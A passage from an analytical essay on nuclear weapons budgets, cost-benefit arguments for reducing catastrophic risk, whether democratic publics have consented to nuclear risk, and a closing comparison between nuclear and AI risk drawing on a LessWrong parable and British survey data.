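The nine nuclear-armed states spent about $119 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025, 19 per cent more than the year before, according to *Premeditated* (2026), a report by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). The United States spent $69.2 billion of this. The figures for some other countries are rough. For example, ICAN assumed that China spends 4 per cent of its military budget on nuclear weapons.

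American nuclear spending is set to rise. In April 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years, including $129 billion for likely overruns (CBO, 2025). The table shows what the Trump administration requested for the 2027 fiscal year. The Pentagon figures come from *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* (Liang, 2026). The others come from the *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the budget request of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which builds and maintains American warheads.

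| Purpose | Request, $ billion | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon nuclear forces | 71.4 | +15% |
| Warheads, laboratories and plants | 27.4 | +35% |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | 2.4 | +1% |
| Cooperative Threat Reduction | 0.2 | −22% |

The first two rows total almost $99 billion, about $300 for each American. The other two total $2.6 billion, about $8 each, and much of that has little to do with war between states. The non-proliferation budget includes $686 million for counterterrorism and emergencies, and only $214 million for the office that works on arms control. Cooperative Threat Reduction, a Pentagon programme, also deals with biological threats, and most of the cut falls on that work. The table leaves out the State Department's diplomats, who cost little compared with submarines.

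Under the worked case's assumptions, the $2.6 billion is well spent if it lowers the chance of the war by one in 550,000. If the government could buy further reductions at a similar price, Americans should want it to spend much more.

### Shulman and Thornley's argument

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley use the same kind of calculation to argue that the American government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes. Other advocates of such spending often appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think voters would reject the sacrifices this argument could require. They also think the argument is unnecessary, because people alive today would gain enough to justify the spending.

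They combine the risks of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and disasters caused by artificial intelligence, counting only events that would kill at least five billion people. In such a catastrophe, the average American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying. They propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and assume these would lower the total risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion if each life is valued at a cautious $7 million.

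They then reduce this figure because cost-benefit analysis gives less weight to later benefits. Using a high rate of 7 per cent a year and treating the whole benefit as if it came at the end of the decade, they get $646 billion. About $517 billion of that would go to Americans who are already alive, which is still more than the package costs. On assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

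The nuclear measures are a small part of the package and would cost no more than about $10 billion. They include taking land-based missiles off high alert, strengthening international inspections and keeping artificial intelligence out of nuclear command systems. On the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley put the risk of nuclear war at around 3 per cent over the next century, or 0.3 per cent a decade, so the measures would only have to remove about half of one per cent of the risk in a decade.

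If they are right, even selfish voters should want the government to do more. This is a problem for Rendall's suggestion that people tolerate nuclear weapons because later generations will bear most of the harm.

### Does the price apply to mass death?

The value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks to individuals, such as accidents at work, and may not apply to a war that could destroy the country. At $13 million each, 110 million lives would be worth $1,430 trillion, nearly 50 times the annual output of the American economy. Nobody could pay that, so the figure makes no sense as the price of preventing a war that was otherwise certain.

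But the worked example lowers each person's risk by one in 3,000, which is not far from the risks that economists study. People are also pricing their own safety, so psychic numbing should matter less. Shulman and Thornley suggest that the true value may be higher, because dying in a nuclear winter is worse than dying in a car crash. However, many households don't have $4,300 for each member, and wages for dangerous jobs only show what people would pay for safety if workers know the danger.

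The American government no longer applies the method consistently, even to ordinary risks. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the lives that its rules on two air pollutants would save, because it considered the estimates too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026).

### Deterrence as risk reduction

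Supporters of deterrence can object that the $99 billion should also count as spending to reduce the risk, since, in their view, nuclear forces prevent war. The money would then be worth spending if it lowered the yearly chance of the war by at least one in 14,500. Someone who believes it does could accept Shulman and Thornley's whole method and still argue for expanding nuclear forces.

The evidence that nuclear weapons prevent war is weaker than officials have sometimes suggested. The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy included a graph in which wartime deaths, as a share of world population, were lower in the nuclear age than at any time since 1600. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* describes a study in which researchers could not reproduce the graph from its stated source. After they corrected the graph's methods, deaths since 1945 looked similar to those in many earlier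 periods. This doesn't show that deterrence fails, since wars might have been worse without it.

Even if deterrence works, the case for spending more depends on what the next billion dollars would achieve. Kimball and Long disagree about how much safety extra warheads would add, and the value of a statistical life can't show who is right.

### Does the money buy the reduction?

Nobody can show that a particular programme would lower the risk by a particular amount. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine many worlds like this one, and say that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This clarifies the assumption but gives little reason to believe it. They acknowledge that experts disagree about what the nuclear measures would do.

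The 2024 survey provides some numbers for one proposal, a secure communications network that would let the leaders of all nuclear-armed states talk during a crisis, even after physical damage or a cyberattack. The median expert thought it would cut the risk of catastrophe by 25 per cent, and that $500 million of funding would raise its chance of being set up from 15 to 25 per cent. For the superforecasters, the network would cut the risk by 15 per cent and the money would raise its chance from 10 to 18 per cent. Multiplying the medians gives a rough idea of what $500 million would buy:

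Experts: 0.10 × 0.25 × 5% = 0.125 percentage points

Superforecasters: 0.08 × 0.15 × 1% = 0.012 percentage points

The experts' answers imply that the network would reduce the risk by more than in the worked case, at a cost of less than a thousandth of what that reduction is worth. Even the superforecasters' answers imply a benefit of about $34 billion, assuming that only one in five of the wars the network prevented would have killed 110 million Americans. The network would still be worth the money if it were only a fiftieth as effective as the superforecasters think.

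These are opinions about a network that does not exist, and 20 years of peace would not show whether it had helped. But it is hard to see how a better telephone line would make war much more likely, so this objection is much weaker against the network than against measures that could raise the risk. Keeping missiles on high alert may discourage an attack but makes an accidental launch more likely, so taking them off alert could raise or lower the total risk. Deep cuts in arsenals could also raise or lower it.

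The public may spend little on lowering the risk of nuclear war without having accepted it. The $1.43 trillion is what people would pay for a reduction they were sure of getting. A voter who would gladly pay her share of that might pay nothing for a programme she doubts will work.

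## Whether tolerating a risk means accepting it, and what follows for claims about society's priorities

Low spending on a risk can have many causes, and so can a lack of protest against it. Anyone who says that society has accepted the risk of nuclear war, or that society neglects it, has to get from what people do to what they think. The argument for acceptance runs roughly as follows:

1. Society knows that nuclear war is an existential threat and does little about it.
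2. What a society does about a known threat shows how much it values reducing that threat.
3. Therefore, society has accepted the threat of nuclear war.

The opposing argument explains the same inaction differently:

1. Society does little about the threat of nuclear war because it pays little attention to it.
2. If society paid attention, it would act.
3. Therefore, society's inaction is an oversight, not a judgement that the risk is worth bearing.

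The argument for acceptance is weakest where it treats behaviour as evidence of values. Suppose that 70 of 100 voters want a smaller arsenal and 60 want lower taxes. One party offers lower taxes and the present arsenal, the other offers higher taxes and a smaller arsenal, and everyone votes on taxes. The low-tax party wins by 60 votes to 40 and keeps the arsenal, although at least 30 of its 60 voters wanted to cut it. Those 30 have shown that they care more about taxes, but not that they think the arsenal is worth its risk, because a country could have both low taxes and fewer warheads if some party offered them together.

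A party would probably offer both if enough voters cared, as a defender could reply. But this shows only that the issue has low salience, which everyone in this dispute agrees on.

The weakest part of the neglect argument is its prediction that an attentive society would act. British voters paid unusual attention to nuclear weapons in 1983 and elected the party that wanted to keep them. In the Maryland study, 85 per cent of voters still wanted a retaliatory force after half an hour of facts and arguments. Knowing more about dangers doesn't seem to settle people's priorities either. Friedman found that Americans judge fairly well how many people most dangers kill but set their priorities by other things. A weaker prediction is that attentive voters would at least demand new treaties, but most voters already favour treaties, so they may lack a way to press for them more than they lack awareness.

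### What the cuts imply

Both arguments assume that society does little about the risk of nuclear war, but the world's total nuclear inventory fell by 83 per cent between 1986 and 2026. Most of that reduction happened in the 1990s, when most voters were thinking about other issues.

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and about 12,000 in 2026. If behaviour shows what a society values, then society must have accepted both totals and changed its mind in between without most people noticing. A simpler explanation is that governments changed their minds and the public had little to do with it. A defender of the acceptance argument can fairly answer that people accept a risk of war, not a number of warheads, and that governments cut what they no longer needed. But acceptance is then compatible both with doing nothing and with the largest cuts in history, so society's behaviour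 can't be evidence that it has accepted the risk.

The cuts are as much of a problem for the neglect argument, because governments made them on a large scale without much public attention. Its defenders could say that leaders' attention is what matters. Rendall says that leaders failed to face the problem, with Gorbachev the major exception, and attributes his overtures to the West partly to economic trouble and partly to deep concern about nuclear war. But if the attention of a few leaders led to the cuts, alerting the whole public is an indirect way to reduce the risk.

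### Do people know enough to accept the risk?

To accept a risk, a person has to know roughly what it is and what the alternatives are. She could agree with a policy without having a say in it, but then the policy is no evidence that she agrees.

Europeans know little about nuclear weapons. The Conversation's *Nagasaki's shadows* describes a June 2018 survey of 7,000 people aged 18 to 50 in nine countries, conducted by the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas and his colleagues. Fewer than 22 per cent could give even the right order of magnitude for the number of nuclear weapons in the world. In Britain, 2.9 per cent of respondents came close to the official figure for their own country's arsenal, as did 1.7 per cent in France. Across the nine countries, 44.5 per cent thought Iran already had nuclear weapons. The article concludes that it is a "massive overstatement" to assume that citizens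 have given informed consent.

This standard may be too strict. Few drivers know how many cars there are in their country, yet they can still accept the risk of driving. It matters more whether people know what a nuclear war would do and how likely one is, and even specialists' estimates of the likelihood vary enormously. If acceptance required good knowledge of the odds, nobody could accept or reject the risk.

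Most young Europeans seem to grasp the basic danger. For *The next generation(s) of Europeans facing nuclear weapons* (Pelopidas, 2017), a polling company surveyed 10,455 people aged 14 to 30 across the European Union. Only 32 per cent denied that having nuclear weapons makes a country vulnerable. Pelopidas treats these denials as a lack of knowledge, because no country can reliably stop a missile attack. But the answers these people chose also included the claim that nuclear weapons protect a country from invasion or attack, so some of them may simply have believed in deterrence.

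Government secrecy is a more serious obstacle, since voters can look up the number of warheads but not an accident that officials have hidden. Van Buuren writes in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* that American officials denied nuclear accidents and greatly understated the cost of the arsenal, and that the government takes an average of 57 years to declassify nuclear documents. At that rate, a document from the Cuban missile crisis would have become public in 2019, when most people who voted in 1962 were dead.

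### Do people have alternatives?

In July 2016 the British parliament voted by 472 to 117 to replace the four submarines that carry the country's nuclear weapons, so Britain's elected representatives had a clear choice. Pelopidas found less evidence of such a choice in France, where neither parliament nor the presidential candidates were proposing to consult voters about a costly renewal of the country's nuclear forces. By October 2016, however, 101 of the 925 members of the French parliament had signed a petition for a referendum on joining a treaty to ban nuclear weapons.

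Deterrence also limits what candidates can tell voters. Suppose a third of voters want a leader who would carry out a nuclear threat, a third want one who would only bluff, and a third want to give up the weapons. The candidate who intends to bluff can't say so, because an enemy would then stop believing the threat, so she has to sound like the candidate who means it. If either of them wins, nobody can tell from the result how many voters were willing to see the weapons used. Van Buuren, who describes this problem, grants that it would largely disappear if the mere existence of the weapons were enough to deter an attack, as some strategists believe.

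Voters could also have choices well short of disarmament. India plans to retaliate some time after an attack instead of within minutes, which could leave time to consult more people. American officials estimated in 1985 that they would have two or three days to decide on a first strike if the Soviet Union attacked Europe, long enough to involve some members of Congress. A voter who believes in deterrence might well prefer such arrangements, but elections have rarely given her a way to ask for them.

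### Guardians and monarchs

The political scientist Robert Dahl discussed nuclear weapons as a case of "guardianship", or rule by a small group who supposedly know best what the public good requires. He had already written in a 1953 essay, quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2016), that the political processes of democracy "do not operate effectively" in atomic energy policy.

Dahl's guardians need moral as well as technical knowledge, and the will to pursue the public good. Knowing how many warheads would survive an attack doesn't make a strategist a better judge than a bus driver of whether a country should threaten to kill millions of civilians, or how much risk of catastrophe it should run to be safer from invasion. Kennette Benedict, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear weapons are not only a threat to our survival but democracy*, adds that guardianship conflicts with the principle that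 citizens are political equals.

The Harvard scholar Elaine Scarry goes further and calls the present arrangement a "thermonuclear monarchy". Soldiers and factory workers can hinder a conventional war by refusing to take part, but a few people can start a nuclear war, and it may be over before anyone else can object. Scarry said in Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014) that Americans had to "get rid of nuclear weapons or get rid of Congress and the citizens".

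Congress still votes on nuclear budgets, so Scarry's claim fits the decision to launch nuclear weapons much better than the decision to own them. Pelopidas drew this distinction at a Vienna seminar summarised in VCDNP's *Europeans Facing Nuclear Weapons Challenges* (2019). The speed of missiles may be a reason to let one person decide on a launch, but it is no reason to exclude voters from decisions about the size of the arsenal.

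Eliminating nuclear weapons might not restore democratic control either. The Carnegie Endowment (2010), reviewing a similar argument by the historian Garry Wills, doubted that Congress would become more responsible without the weapons, since American governments had adopted many of the same secretive practices to fight terrorism.

### The case for letting governments decide

Voters elect governments to make decisions for them, and few people think a country should hold a referendum on every new submarine. Van Buuren accepts that democracies renew their consent to keeping nuclear weapons each time they approve a defence budget, though this is not consent to any particular use of them.

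Officials also seem to consider what voters want. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment with British members of parliament and British and American government employees. The researchers varied the level of public support for a nuclear strike, and greater support made participants significantly more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none.

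Leaving the matter to officials may even make nuclear use less likely. Political Violence at a Glance's *What Europeans Think About US Nuclear Weapons* reports that most of the European public opposed nuclear use in every scenario the researchers proposed, but elites were even more reluctant.

These are reasonable grounds for thinking that governments are entitled to decide, but they don't show that voters agree with the decision. A central bank may be entitled to raise interest rates, but the increase isn't evidence that homeowners wanted more expensive mortgages. The acceptance argument is about what people value, so it needs evidence that they agree.

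Pelopidas looked for such evidence in the poll of young Europeans. It measured whether they felt safer because of nuclear weapons, whether they were satisfied with the policies made in their name, and whether they accepted the vulnerability that comes with having the weapons. On these measures, support was below 30 per cent in every country with a representative sample. The last measure is close to a direct test of acceptance, and few respondents said they accepted the vulnerability. Pelopidas found that respondents were concerned about nuclear weapons but felt unable to affect the outcome. In his later survey of nine countries, about 70 per cent wanted a voice in nuclear policy, though saying so in a survey takes little effort.

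Low support for present policy doesn't mean that most Europeans want to disarm. *Western Europeans reluctant to develop nuclear arsenals* (Smith, 2025) reports that only 28 to 37 per cent of people in Denmark, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden wanted their countries to build nuclear weapons. Most people in France and Britain, which already have nuclear weapons, supported having them. A French citizen can want France to keep its weapons but dislike how the government handles them.

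Pelopidas has since compared polls from 2019 and 2024 in the same nine countries. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which hosted a seminar on the results, says Europeans did not become more favourable to nuclear weapons between the two polls, despite the war in Ukraine. Most felt powerless over nuclear policy, and they underestimated how many of their fellow citizens supported disarmament. This mistake could help explain why the public has been quiet. People who think they are in a small minority tend to keep their opinions to themselves, and their silence makes others who agree feel alone too.

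Opinion may have changed since 2024. In *Home alone*, Kobzová and Zerka (2026) find that Europeans now want to rely more on themselves for defence, which could make European nuclear weapons more attractive.

### Accepting a risk for other people

Even if every voter in the nuclear-armed democracies accepted the risk, they would be accepting it partly on behalf of people in other countries. More than half of the world's people live in countries without nuclear weapons, and a large nuclear war could starve many of them. Their governments can't vote on the American or Russian arsenal, and the 75 that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons have rejected them about as clearly as a government can.

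Van Buuren applies two principles from democratic theory to this problem. Under the first, everyone affected by a decision should have a part in making it, and under the second, everyone coerced by a state should have a say in how it coerces them. Both principles would give everyone in the world a say, because nuclear war would have global effects and deterrence works by threatening entire populations.

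American voters can't accept the risk of nuclear war on Brazil's behalf, whether or not Brazilians should have a vote on American missiles. This answers the objection that the first principle demands too much, since American interest rates and Chinese coal plants also affect foreigners and hardly anyone thinks foreigners should vote on them.

Citizens of allied countries are a harder case, because their elected governments chose American protection. Even so, Euronews (2025) reports that 63 per cent of Italians and 59 per cent of Germans oppose one part of that protection, the American nuclear weapons in their countries. They can elect a government that asks the United States to remove the weapons, but they can't vote out the president who would decide whether to use them.

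People who are not yet born can't accept a risk. Today's voters might decide for them, as parents decide for children, but a good parent takes risks with a child mainly for the child's benefit. Rendall thinks people alive today get most of the benefit of deterrence. Later generations could benefit too, if deterrence has prevented a world war that would have left them much poorer. So whether anyone could reasonably accept the risk for them depends on how likely and how destructive war would be with and without nuclear weapons, which is disputed. Some of the people who will live with today's decisions are already alive. The youngest people in Pelopidas's 2015 poll were 14, too young to vote on programmes that would keep their countries or their continent nuclear-armed for 40 years.

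The claim that society has accepted the risk is therefore too broad to defend. A claim about particular people and a particular policy would be easier to defend, for example that most British voters in 1983 accepted their country's own nuclear weapons. The claim that society neglects the risk should also specify whom it means, because officials who spend their careers on nuclear strategy are not neglecting the subject, whatever the public does. *Gambling with our security?*, a column from the British research group BASIC, urges the public to reach "a conscious decision" on how much nuclear risk it will bear, which implies that the public had not yet made one.

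### From nuclear weapons to artificial intelligence

Some writers use the nuclear case to predict how society will treat other dangers. *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs* (Gwern, 2014), a story on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a country that develops a powerful technology and uses an early version abroad, with horrific results. A famous scientist proposes that the country threaten its main rival with destruction unless the rival lets inspectors check that it isn't developing the technology too. The politicians do nothing useful, the rival catches up, and an arms race begins. At the end, Gwern reveals that the technology is nuclear fission and the scientist is John von Neumann. The moral is that if political leaders failed to stop such an obvious danger, we have little reason to expect them to manage artificial intelligence (AI) any better.

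One commenter agreed that nuclear weapons are some evidence for this, but thought the story was too grim. The commenter wrote that governments have tried to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and to reduce stockpiles, and that a greater risk might provoke a more serious response. The cuts do show that an arms race can be partly reversed. But the world total peaked 41 years after Hiroshima, and the cuts could come that late only because nobody had used the weapons in the meantime. A late response would be much less useful against an AI system that did irreversible harm soon after someone built it.

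The story also treats the rejection of the scientist's plan as a failure, which is doubtful. Another commenter pointed out that the plan would have required the United States to inspect every possible rival forever and always be ready to destroy any that resisted. If the plan was bad, the politicians may have been right to ignore it.

The analogy between nuclear weapons and AI is weak in other ways too. Gwern argues that inspectors could have controlled nuclear weapons because a bomb programme needs large amounts of uranium ore and specialised equipment. Copying a finished AI model requires neither, so even complete success in controlling nuclear weapons might not have carried over to AI. People's reasons for tolerating the two technologies also differ. Those who accept nuclear weapons mostly believe that the threat of using them prevents war, whereas people accept AI because they want to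 use it.

The public has also given the two dangers very different amounts of thought. In the summer of 2024, Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years (*British public perception of existential risks*, 2024). They compared the answers with those from a 2023 YouGov poll in which people chose up to three causes from a list.

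| Cause of extinction | Named without a list, 2024 | Chosen from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war (2024: nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction) | 42% | 55% |
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

When asked about extinction, many people immediately think of nuclear weapons, more than four times as many as think of AI. Hardly anyone names nuclear war as the country's main problem, but it is hard to attribute this to people never having considered the danger.

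For AI, inattention was a more plausible explanation in 2024. Nearly twice as many people chose AI from a list as named it unprompted, although those given the list seem to have picked fewer causes overall. Elsey and Moss suggest that people without the list may not have thought of AI, or may have feared it would sound silly. If so, people were quiet about AI and nuclear war for different reasons, and neither case is a good guide to the other. AI has become much more prominent since summer 2024, so the gap between the two has probably narrowed.
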